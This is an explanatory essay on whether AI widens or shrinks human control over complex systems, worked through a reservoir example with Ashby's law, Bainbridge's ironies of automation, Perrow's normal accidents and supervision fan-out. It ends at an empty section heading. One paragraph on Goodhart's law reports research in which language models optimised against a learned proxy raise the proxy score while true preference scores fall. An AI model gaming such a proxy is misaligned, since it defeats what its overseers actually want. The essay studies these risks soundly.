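# Whether AI widens or shrinks human control over complex systems

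## What human control of a complex system consists of

Human control of a complex system is the ability of a person or group to set attainable goals for it and reliably achieve them. A system is complex when it has so many interacting parts that no single person can follow it in detail or predict the behavior of the whole from the parts alone. Power grids, factories, computer networks, financial markets and public services are examples. People run them with automated equipment, which increasingly includes artificial intelligence (AI), software that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions from the data it receives.

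Some argue that AI widens human control because it lets people set and reach goals in systems too large and fast for them to steer unaided. Others argue that AI shrinks human control because it leaves people nominally in charge of systems they can no longer understand, correct or do without.

For example, the operator of a reservoir has to keep the water between the 40- and 45-metre marks on the dam. Below 40 metres the town's intake runs dry, and above 45 the valley floods. Rivers bring water in and gates let it out.

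### Control as setting and reaching goals

Most older definitions of control apply to a single field. In engineering, control means adjusting an input to make an output behave as desired; in the military, it means a commander's authority over subordinate units. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader definition, meant to cover a government or a schoolteacher as well as a thermostat. It defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states. For example, if an operator wants to keep a water level between 40 and 45 metres, the goal is the set of all states in which the level is within that range.

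Each qualification rules out something that isn't control. An operator doesn't control a reservoir if she wants it full but no rain comes, or if it fills only by luck. She also doesn't control it if the water would stay between the marks without her. Chin and colleagues illustrate this last point with the sunrise, which people want and get every day but don't control.

They also distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* used to reach it. The water authority and its operator are entities; the gauges, gates, software and night staff make up the system. Control is then a relation between a goal and a system, so the same people can have it for one goal and lack it for another. For example, an operator with large gates and a small catchment has good control over the upper limit but hardly any over the lower limit, because gates can release water but not add it.

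Chin and colleagues leave it to whoever sets the goal, and to the context, to decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". That flexibility is reasonable for a concept that has to cover everything from thermostats to parliaments, but it creates a loophole. An operator who cannot hold the level between 40 and 45 metres can widen the target range to between 35 and 50 metres and report that her control has improved. Any comparison of control before and after automation therefore means little unless the goal and the standard of reliability stay the same.

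Some social theorists would reject the attempt to define human control of a complex system. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that a political system runs on its own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb it but never command it. Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how the system works and then shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who reliably gets the result she wanted this way is in control. Their reply settles whether successful attunement counts as control, but leaves open the factual question of how often anyone gets reliable results in a market or a democracy.

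### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues argue that an entity needs four things to be in control, the first of which is the ability to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. Some goals serve others. The authority wants a valley with enough water and no floods, so it sets the two marks for that purpose and chooses each day's gate opening to stay within them. In a drought it may have to lower the bottom mark. If it can't, because its board is deadlocked or because it spent heavily on software with the old marks built in, it has lost some control even though every gate still works. Chin and colleagues include the software problem among the ways AI can reduce its owners' control, since the expense of altering the machine discourages them from changing their goals.

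The entity also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The operator reads the gauge, decides how far to open the gates, opens them, and reads the gauge again to see the effect. Silt can block the gauge and a motor can jam, but deciding is the hardest part because it requires a model of how the lake will respond. Chin and colleagues draw here on a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby in cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Rain in the hills reaches the lake hours later, so an operator who responds only to the present level opens and closes the gates too late.

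A faultless loop is still useless if the available responses are too few or too weak, which is the point of what cyberneticists call the law of requisite variety. For the reservoir the arithmetic is short:

rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) ÷ surface area of the lake

Suppose the lake covers 2 square kilometres, a storm brings in 300 cubic metres of water a second, and the gates can pass at most 200. The surplus of 100 cubic metres a second raises the level by 18 centimetres an hour. An operator who starts a metre below the upper mark has about five and a half hours, and she cannot extend that time however well she manages the gates. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will in fact do (effective variety). A rule that holds the gates to half their maximum discharge to protect a campsite downstream reduces only the effective variety, but the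 water then rises twice as fast. Control also depends on how often the operator reads the gauge. If she reads it once a day, she could find the lake more than four metres higher than at her last reading.

The remaining requirement is that the goals of the parts serve the goal of the whole. If the manager of the dam's power station earns a bonus on electricity sold, he will want the lake high, while the flood officer wants it low before the storm season. Even if both do their jobs well, the lake's level will depend on how their dispute turns out. Chin and colleagues call this a horizontal conflict. In a vertical conflict, a subordinate pursues something other than what the superior wanted. In their example, a delivery driver who earns a bonus for parcels delivered scans each barcode at the right address but keeps the parcel. Goals have to agree only where they affect each other, so the authority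 need not concern itself with an operator's guitar lessons. Stricter rules for keeping subordinates aligned usually also remove responses that they may one day need.

These requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One can blame a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the temperature, or conflicting goals, because the goal of frequent launches worked against the goal of safe ones. The list is more useful for finding remedies than for assigning a failure to one cause.

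Nobody fully meets all four requirements, so control is a matter of degree. Losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but it sank with five. Similarly, a jammed gate only needs repair, as long as the other gates can carry the flow.

### Automation and the operator's place in the loop

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. This definition covers both a float that shuts a valve and a program that has learned from thirty years of river records when to open the gates, though only the program is AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), likewise counts decisions as automated whether they are made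 by fixed rules or by machine learning. The difference matters considerably to the operator, because she can read a fixed rule, whereas a learned model is usually more opaque and harder to predict.

Once automation moves the gates, her work becomes supervisory control, in which she sets the machine's targets, watches it run the process and intervenes when needed. If the program proposes each gate movement and waits for her approval, she is *in the loop*. If the gates move by themselves while she watches and can stop them, she is *on the loop*. If she neither approves nor watches, she is *out of the loop*. These terms describe only her role in the machine's individual actions. She may still choose the two marks when she is out of the loop, or approve two hundred movements a day without having any say in the marks.

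The EDPS warns that operators can be formally in the loop yet unable to monitor the system in a meaningful way. Its example is the Polish employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had too many cases and too little training to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The advisers lacked what philosophers call meaningful human control.

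### Control over a machine and control through it

Most writing on AI and "loss of control" concerns machines that people cannot restrain. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People's control over a machine can grow while the control they have through it, over a river, a market or a society, shrinks, or the reverse.

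An operator who regulates a lake's level with a hand-winched gate has complete control over the gate but poor control over the water, because she has to sleep and storms come at night. An automatic controller takes over the gate and, if it works, keeps the lake within its limits on more nights of the year. If the water authority responds to a scare by ordering her to approve every gate movement, she regains control of the gate, but she may lose control of the lake's level in a flash flood, when forty approvals are waiting on her screen.

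The river can also become harder to manage while the machine follows its instructions perfectly. If the owners of six upstream dams install controllers that follow the hourly price of electricity, the inflow starts to jump in ways the operator's own controller has never had to handle. Chin and colleagues describe the same problem in institutions, where AI-generated evidence and papers are cheap enough to overwhelm courts and research journals. People then lose control of the court or journal even though no AI has gained it.

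Unlike a river, a market or a society has parts with their own goals. A delivery company cannot control its drivers directly, so it sets rules and offers bonuses, and the drivers respond in their own interest. Similarly, a government that steers through software may have full control of the software and still be unable to predict how citizens or traders will respond. Proof that staff can switch the software off is therefore not enough to show that the government controls the market or society, which requires records of how people actually responded.

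### Whose control it is

Control always belongs to somebody, but the phrase "human control" tends to leave unclear who that is. Suppose farmers below the dam used to call the gatekeeper and ask her to delay a release until the hay was in. The authority then replaces her with a controller that holds the level more reliably than she did. The authority gains control, but the farmers lose some because they no longer have anyone to call. Chin and colleagues describe a political version, in which a government uses AI to strengthen its control at the people's expense. EDPS points to a related imbalance between those who run automated decision systems and the people affected by the decisions, who may not even know that a machine was involved.

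The total amount of control can change, however. The authority and the farmers both gain if floods become rarer, and both lose if the controller fails. Chin and colleagues see a risk of many such losses at once, citing a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one supplier could disable many of its customers at the same time.

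The question of whose control is at stake also complicates expert forecasts. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports a canvass of experts by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Elon University. It asked whether by 2035 "smart machines, bots and systems powered by artificial intelligence" would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" that was "relevant to their lives". Of the 540 technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists who took part, 56% answered no and 44% yes.

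These percentages describe only the respondents. According to the method notes in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, the organisers e-mailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public and received about five replies for every hundred invitations. People chose whether to answer, and those invited could pass the link on. Of those who gave their location, 73% were in North America. The notes also describe the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that the answer will be yes, so the figure may include people who hope for that outcome without predicting it. All the respondents answered between 29 June and 8 August 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT.

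Respondents who answered no argued mainly that the companies and governments behind the technology have little incentive to hand control to users, that people prefer convenience, and that the systems are too complicated for individuals to direct. Those who answered yes expected regulation and new social norms to catch up, or expected customers to demand control and firms to supply it. Both groups were discussing individuals' control over decisions that affect their own lives, which is the farmers' question and only indirectly the operator's. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, one of the respondents, expected society to ask "which humans are in control" and whether they understand the consequences of the systems they operate. Another respondent, Stephen Downes, objected in a 2023 post also titled *The Future of Human Agency* that the question could mean whether technology that gives people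 this control could exist, whether some of it will exist, or whether most technology will be like that. He was confident that it would exist but much less sure that people would be using it, and he noted that credit decisions would stay with the credit agency in any case.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can establish what follows from stated conditions. For example, gates that pass 200 cubic metres a second cannot hold a lake's level steady against an inflow of 300. Theory cannot establish how often such inflows occur. Experiments can show that a machine's advice changes what people do. In a 2023 study described by EDPS, 27 radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. However, researchers choose the task in such experiments, and the sessions are short. Operating records cover years of service, including uneventful days, but seldom show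 what would have happened without the machine. Accident investigators and official inquiries can establish who knew what and when in a single failure, but they cannot provide a failure rate because they start from failures. Trials in real service, with a comparison group that goes without the tool, are the best test of whether it helps, although a six-month trial will show little about skills that take ten years to fade.

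## The theoretical case that AI widens control

The argument that AI widens human control has four premises:

1. A controller needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it faces.
2. Modern societies produce more disturbances than their institutions can match unaided.
3. AI adds sensing, prediction and response.
4. People keep the choice of goals.

If all four premises hold, people with AI can reliably achieve goals they previously could not. Only the premise about responses has a mathematical proof. The other three are claims about institutions, machines and people, and critics have attacked each one.

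### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The proof comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), in which the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby treats regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance, and the other sees it and picks a response. A table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response gives the outcome. To rule out games that are too easy, Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so that different disturbances give different outcomes if the response stays the same.

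The rest is counting. Take any one outcome. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into it, so if there are R responses, at most R disturbances can end there. All D disturbances have to end somewhere, and therefore

number of outcomes ≥ D ÷ R

Suppose the river can reach the reservoir at any of 64 whole-number rates, from 0 to 63 cubic metres a second, and the operator wants to release exactly what comes in. The outcome is the difference between inflow and release. If her gates have 8 settings, at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 outcomes remain possible. Settings of 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 achieve that minimum, leaving a surplus of 0 to 7 cubic metres a second, depending on the inflow. If the gates have 64 settings, she can reduce the outcomes to one by matching each inflow with an equal release. The law doesn't guarantee this result, because she could use the settings badly.

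Engineers usually express this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of 64 disturbances takes 6 bits, and identifying one of 8 responses takes 3. Division then becomes subtraction, so at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits of variation remain in the outcomes. With 64 responses, the minimum is 6 − 6 = 0 bits. Doubling the number of responses adds one bit and removes at most one bit of variation.

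The law limits the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. If the 8 gate settings ran from 0 to 7 instead, the operator could still limit the outcomes to 8, but these would be surpluses of 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56. A surplus of 56 raises a lake of 2 square kilometres by 10 centimetres an hour, while a surplus of 7 raises it by just over 1 centimetre an hour.

What a controller can observe limits how many responses it can use. Ashby shows that a regulator can cancel no more variety than it can carry as a channel of communication. If the operator has 64 gate settings but her gauge distinguishes only 8 bands of inflow, she has no grounds for choosing more than 8 different settings, and 8 outcomes remain. The argument for AI therefore includes sensing. A program that reads every gauge in the catchment can give her more information about the inflow, but this adds nothing if the gates are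 too few.

*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page on his work, describes the law as "a very simple theorem of information theory". Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment, because it concerns only how outcomes can be arranged in a table, and that no new device could overturn it. An AI system can therefore supply the missing responses or information, but it cannot remove the need for them.

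### Whether societies outrun their institutions

Many real systems don't meet Ashby's condition, which makes them easier to control. For example, many different blows to a tortoise's shell have the same harmless result, even if the tortoise does nothing. Ashby allows for such cases by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to D ÷ (k × R). If the lake is large enough that differences within each group of four neighbouring inflows don't matter, 8 gate settings can reduce 64 disturbances to 64 ÷ (4 × 8) = 2 outcomes.

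*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, disputes Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. Its example is a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment. An institution may likewise need far fewer responses than the number of different disturbances it could face.

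Disturbances may also be less varied than they look. If six upstream dams can each hold or release water, there are 64 possible combinations, but only two if all six follow the same hourly electricity price. Ashby calls such a regularity a constraint, and argues that a regulator with fixed capacity has little chance of controlling a very large system unless it finds some constraints. I think this is the strongest theoretical reason to expect AI to widen control, because machine learning finds regularities in large bodies of data.

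Nobody can count the disturbances a whole society produces, because the number depends on how finely one distinguishes them. Ashby still applied his law to a dictatorship. He concluded that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to one man-power and no more, adding that the future would have to test this. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers such applications to institutions and nations "more art than science", and he has a point. The claim that disturbances outnumber the responses institutions have can be tested for a reservoir in a flash flood, where one can list the inflows and gate settings, but for a country it is a plausible metaphor.

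Institutions also avoid the problem by dividing it. Ashby observed that most of the world consists of loosely connected parts. Turning a page, for example, doesn't change the lights or move the table. Where that holds, a local office can regulate the lake in each valley, and no national office needs to match the disturbances of all the valleys. The case for AI is therefore stronger where the parts affect one another, as in a power grid, than where local offices already cope.

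### Prediction and the good regulator theorem

Prediction improves control because it lets a controller act before an error occurs. Conant and Ashby (1970) illustrate this with a cow in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A centre in the cow's brain triggers heat production once the blood has cooled, so it can't prevent some cooling. But when ice-cold air blows past the animal, nerves in the skin trigger the response before the blood cools, and this kind of regulation can in principle be perfect. In a reservoir, the gauge on the lake corresponds to the brain centre, and a forecast of rain in the hills to the nerves in the skin.

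Conant and Ashby's paper is better known for the good regulator theorem, which is narrower than the claim people often cite it to prove, that every successful controller contains a model of what it controls. The theorem is about optimal regulators, which make the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability, as small as possible. Suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes chose a response leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. Shifting some of the probability towards whichever outcome was already more common would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all. Every response it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can discard all but one of them without loss. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean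 by a model.

A card on the operator's wall that lists a gate setting for each inflow is a model in this sense, even if neither she nor the card's author knows any hydrology. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also overstates what they proved, because they concede that some optimal regulators are not models, although they regard those as unnecessarily complex.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes the same criticism and offers a replacement under which every good regulator does have a model. However, the model may be trivial, and it depends on how an observer chooses to interpret the system, not on the system alone. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sees little immediate use for the 1970 theorem in the study of neural networks, partly because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. One premise is that the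 regulator can respond to the true state of the system, but a dam operator has only a gauge that may have silted up. Another is that the probabilities of the system's states stay roughly constant. Conant and Ashby note that if these probabilities drift, the regulator's rule has to change too. This matters for anyone using a program trained on thirty years of river records in a changing climate.

Chin and colleagues therefore rely too heavily on the theorem when they argue that decision-makers need a model. The delay between rainfall and rising water is a better reason to have one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a successful AI controller understands the river, let alone that its owners do. AI clearly adds capacity, since a program can store a far longer list of states and responses than a card or a person can.

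### Beer's two remedies and Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, turned Ashby's law into advice for organisations. A manager faces more variety than she can handle, so she can either reduce the variety that reaches her, which Beer called attenuation, or amplify her own. Weekly summaries are attenuators, as are alarms that sound only outside set limits. Delegation is an amplifier, because subordinates respond on her behalf to things she never hears about. AI can do both. It can condense ten thousand sensor readings into one warning, then work out a separate movement for each gate. The drawback of attenuation is that whoever designs the filter decides in advance what the manager will not see.

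Beer got the chance to try this on Chile's economy. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising firms quickly and had few people to manage them. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited Beer to help, and the result was Project Cybersyn, whose history Eden Medina tells in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a mainframe program compared them with the expected range. If a figure fell outside that range, the factory's managers heard first and had a set time to correct the problem. The alert went to the next level up only if they failed. The government received only the problems that nobody below had solved, and the factories stayed free to respond in their own way.

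The network's hardest test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex machines to learn where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks they still had, usually put at about 200. Some supplies kept moving, and the strike ended in early November. By then Allende had also brought military officers into his cabinet, so it is uncertain how much the telex network contributed.

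Whatever Cybersyn achieved came mostly from helping people communicate. Its statistical program was less useful because the data tended to arrive late. In *The Planning Machine* (2014), Evgeny Morozov describes a cement factory manager who noticed a looming coal shortage and travelled to the mine to resolve it. Cybersyn's warning reached him several days later. The operations room never went beyond a prototype, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn is decent evidence that faster communication gives a government more ways to respond to an emergency, but it never ran long enough to show whether a computer can help steer an economy in ordinary times.

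### Hayek's knowledge problem

The late coal warning fits an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in pieces, scattered among people who know their own circumstances. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers. A planning office would learn about the empty space only after the ship had left.

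Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers economise on it without needing to know why. In Beer's terms, a price is an attenuator that compresses a great many events into one figure. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but not state it. A gatekeeper with forty years' experience may open the gates at the right moment but be unable to tell a planner how she knew.

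The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that an electronic computer could now solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. That answered the objection that the arithmetic was too hard, but not Hayek's objection, which was about where the numbers in the equations would come from. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig try to answer Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI can turn local knowledge into a form that others can transmit and can process much more of it in one place, which would make centralised decisions more attractive than before. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), deny that more computing power helps. They argue that the relevant knowledge arises only when people trade their own property and bear the gains and losses, so a planner who abolished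 the market would not have it.

AI has weakened the part of Hayek's case that rests on tacit knowledge. A program can learn from thousands of recorded gate movements without the gatekeeper having to explain them. Boettke and Candela's point still holds, since records of what farmers paid for water last year don't show what they would want if water had no price. Farmers who know that a program allocates water according to their orders will also order more than they need. They can buy AI too, and if their software doubles the number of distinct disturbances the authority faces, Ashby's law requires the authority to double its number of distinct responses to keep the same level of control.

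How much this matters depends on the goal. A water authority needs to know what each farmer's hay is worth if it uses AI to divide water among the farmers, but not if it uses AI to keep a lake's level within a set range. To divide the water, it may do better to let the farmers trade it.

### Whether the added variety belongs to the machine

Some critics accept that AI adds responses but object that they are the machine's responses, not the operator's. The operator who used to choose among 8 gate settings now watches a program choose among 64, and her own range of responses hasn't grown.

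Ashby's answer was that people can regulate more than they could by hand if they use machines to do it. Suppose a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a one-bit choice between heating and cooling, or 36,500 bits a year. If the owner can build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of design choices, she gets about 36 times as much regulation over the year as she put in. Similarly, twenty men who could never keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature by hand might manage it by maintaining two thousand air conditioners. In both cases the machines counter the disturbances, and people still get the temperature they wanted.

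Ashby acknowledged that this is supplementation, because the extra regulation comes from elsewhere. In another of his examples, a man with an unsteady electricity supply picks a stabiliser from a catalogue of three. His choice supplies less than two bits, and the rest of the regulation comes from the manufacturer's skill. Most organisations that buy AI are in the same position. They gain control over their river or their accounts but come to depend on a supplier whose work they may be unable to check.

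The critics have a stronger case when the controller fails. Suppose the reservoir's controller can fail in 64 ways and the supervisor has only a stop button. If stopping leaves the gates in a safe position, all 64 faults lead to the same acceptable outcome, so Ashby's condition doesn't apply and one button is enough. In a flood, however, no fixed gate position stays safe for long. With the controller off, 64 different inflows again produce 64 different outcomes, and the operator has to supply the missing responses unless the authority has a fallback, a tested way to keep the service running without its automation.

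### Measured targets and real goals

Having more possible responses can also widen people's choice of goals. Chin and colleagues point out that an entity with more variety can plausibly pursue outcomes it previously had no reason to consider, much as someone who comes into money can make plans they couldn't afford before. But an automatic controller pursues whatever target its designers managed to specify and measure, which may be a poor substitute for what people want.

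A reservoir controller with 64 gate settings can hold the lake perfectly still by releasing exactly what flows in, but it then passes every surge straight down the valley. A less precise controller that let the lake rise and fall between the two marks would absorb some of those surges. If the real goal is to protect the valley, the extra gate settings have made the outcome worse, even though the gauge on the dam shows a perfectly steady lake.

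When the measured system contains people, they respond to the target too. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. For example, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that English hospitals under pressure to deal with emergency patients within four hours sometimes left them waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when patients came through the door.

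The same thing can happen without anyone gaming the measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against a learned proxy for human preferences, and used a separate model's score as the true preferences. With more optimisation, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxy models did better, so careful measurement helps. But the researchers could see the decline only because they had built the true score themselves. A water authority has no true score to check against, so it has to learn from the people downstream that its target was wrong.

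## The theoretical case that AI shrinks control

The case that AI widens control assumes that people who use a machine to respond in more ways can still check its work, take over when it fails and change its goals. Critics describe five ways people can lose these abilities even if the machine never works against its owners. Operators can fall out of practice, a system's parts can interact too fast for anyone to follow, one person can have too many machines to supervise, organisations can come to depend on software they cannot replace, and a whole society can stop needing the people it serves.

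### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge responded to engineers' common argument that machines should replace operators because operators are unreliable. She argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator automate only the tasks they know how to automate. This leaves the operator with the hardest work, which usually includes taking over when something has gone wrong.

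Automation also takes away the practice that this work needs. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging around its target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. If a reservoir operator takes over in a storm and the lake level starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether a gate is faulty or she has misjudged how far to open it.

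An operator's knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need time to get a feel for the state of the plant. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

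Watching the machine is no easier, because people can't keep their attention on a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely mostly on alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Checking the machine's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If the water authority bought a program because it makes better decisions about the river than the operator does, her own judgement isn't good enough to check them.

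Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, add that many systems work only because people quietly adapt them. They cite a 1996 study of operating rooms with new patient-monitoring equipment for heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to label each channel, reset the sensors to zero and assemble a special display before every operation. The teams came to call this display the "normal" screen. A designer who sees such improvisation as human unreliability and removes it may make the equipment unusable.

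This shows that automation makes operators worse at taking over, but control can still improve overall. Suppose a valley has 200 storms, and an operator working by hand mishandles one in fifty, causing four floods. With an automatic controller that copes with 190 of the storms, she handles only the other 10. If lack of practice makes her mishandle one in five of those, there are two floods. The number of floods halves even though her error rate is ten times higher. Automation would cause more flooding only if she mishandled more than four of the ten.

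Bainbridge herself reported studies in which automation helped. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots in an aircraft emergency planned in more depth when the autopilot did the flying. Bainbridge also suggested remedies: some manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. These remedies cost money, and the most reliable systems may need the most training because they give operators the least practice. Strauch concluded in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that decades of research and accident investigations had not solved the problems Bainbridge raised.

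Counting floods also ignores their size. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If one gate is slowly jamming and the controller opens the others a little further each day, the operator may learn of the problem only when the others are fully open and the lake is still rising. If failures become fewer but larger, the town could have less control over what it cares about most.

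### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Practice does little to prepare people for a failure that nobody imagined. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce such failures however well people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, which makes a failure hard to understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that their parts affect one another so fast that there is little time to work out what is wrong and stop the failure from spreading.

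Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. As Strauch notes, Perrow blamed the system more than its operators. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are common.

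Safety devices don't necessarily help, since each adds another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some fuel melted. Perrow thought reorganising the staff would not help either. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central command and drilled responses, and he argued that no organisation can have both.

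Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but not very complex, because one fault tends to lead to the next in an order that engineers can foresee. AI could make them more complex. If AI controllers at six upstream dams all react to the same electricity price, a market fault can cause a surge of water, and operators won't be able to tell why from the river gauges. But a program that forecasts the surge six hours ahead loosens the coupling by giving people time to think. Perrow's theory therefore counts against AI that adds connections or removes delays, but not against AI in general.

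A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, challenged Perrow by studying organisations that had run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They found that crews on US Navy aircraft carriers avoided his dilemma by switching between two ways of working. In quiet periods, orders came down through the ranks. When aircraft were landing in quick succession, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger could halt operations.

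The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near misses, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At one base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors. Staff stopped them before take-off. Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory more than the Berkeley group's.

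Neither Perrow nor the Berkeley group can say how often accidents should happen, because Perrow's theory can explain almost any accident afterwards and the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. But the group's work suggests that good records depend partly on constant practice and crews who know their equipment thoroughly. Bainbridge argues that automation erodes both, so an organisation that automates can't assume it will stay as reliable as it was.

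### How many machines one person can supervise

Automation also lets an employer give each supervisor more machines. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control robots, proposed a measure of the limit in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called it fan-out:

number of machines = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long a machine can run acceptably on its own, and attention time is how long the supervisor needs to set it right. If each machine runs for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, she can serve 30 ÷ 3 = 10 others while one runs, so she can supervise 11 in total. A full round takes 11 × 3 = 33 minutes, so she returns to each machine just as its 30 minutes end.

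This works only if the machines need her in turn, and it leaves her no spare time. If each visit takes 4 minutes instead of 3, a round of 11 takes 44 minutes, and each machine waits for 10 of them. If all 11 need help at once, she reaches the first immediately, the second after 3 minutes, the third after 6 and the last after 30, for an average wait of 15 minutes.

How much a wait matters depends on what happens during it. An operator can usually tolerate a lake rising 9 centimetres in half an hour, but she can't leave a chemical reactor that long if it overheats in 7 minutes. If no machine may wait more than 6 minutes, she can supervise only three, because a fourth would wait 9. The formula gives the number of machines she can keep running on an ordinary day, but she may be able to rescue far fewer in a crisis.

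If machines fail independently, she will almost never have to attend to all 11 at once. This is why Ashby's twenty men could plausibly maintain two thousand air conditioners. But a shared cause can make many machines fail at the same time. A storm can overwhelm every dam in a region, and a bad software update can disable every controller that receives it. Running many copies of one AI model makes such shared faults more likely, even if each copy is very reliable.

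AI can lengthen the time a machine runs unattended, but this can also increase the attention each machine needs. If a better controller runs for 300 minutes instead of 30 and still needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 300 ÷ 3 + 1 = 101 machines. But a supervisor who looks at each machine only every five hours has to work out what has happened since. If that raises the attention time to 15 minutes, the lower end of Bainbridge's range for getting a feel for a plant, the limit falls to 300 ÷ 15 + 1 = 21. When all 21 fail together, the last waits five hours, and a lake rising at 18 centimetres an hour rises 90 centimetres in that time.

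Software can also handle the easy calls and rank the rest, putting the most urgent lake first. This helps, provided that the fault behind the calls has not also affected the ranking. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, sees a similar overload in government, where officials lack the time to audit complex algorithms, and poorly governed algorithms then add to their work. He too thinks AI could filter some of the load. His version is an analogy, because nobody has measured how much attention time a parliament has.

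### Competition and dependence

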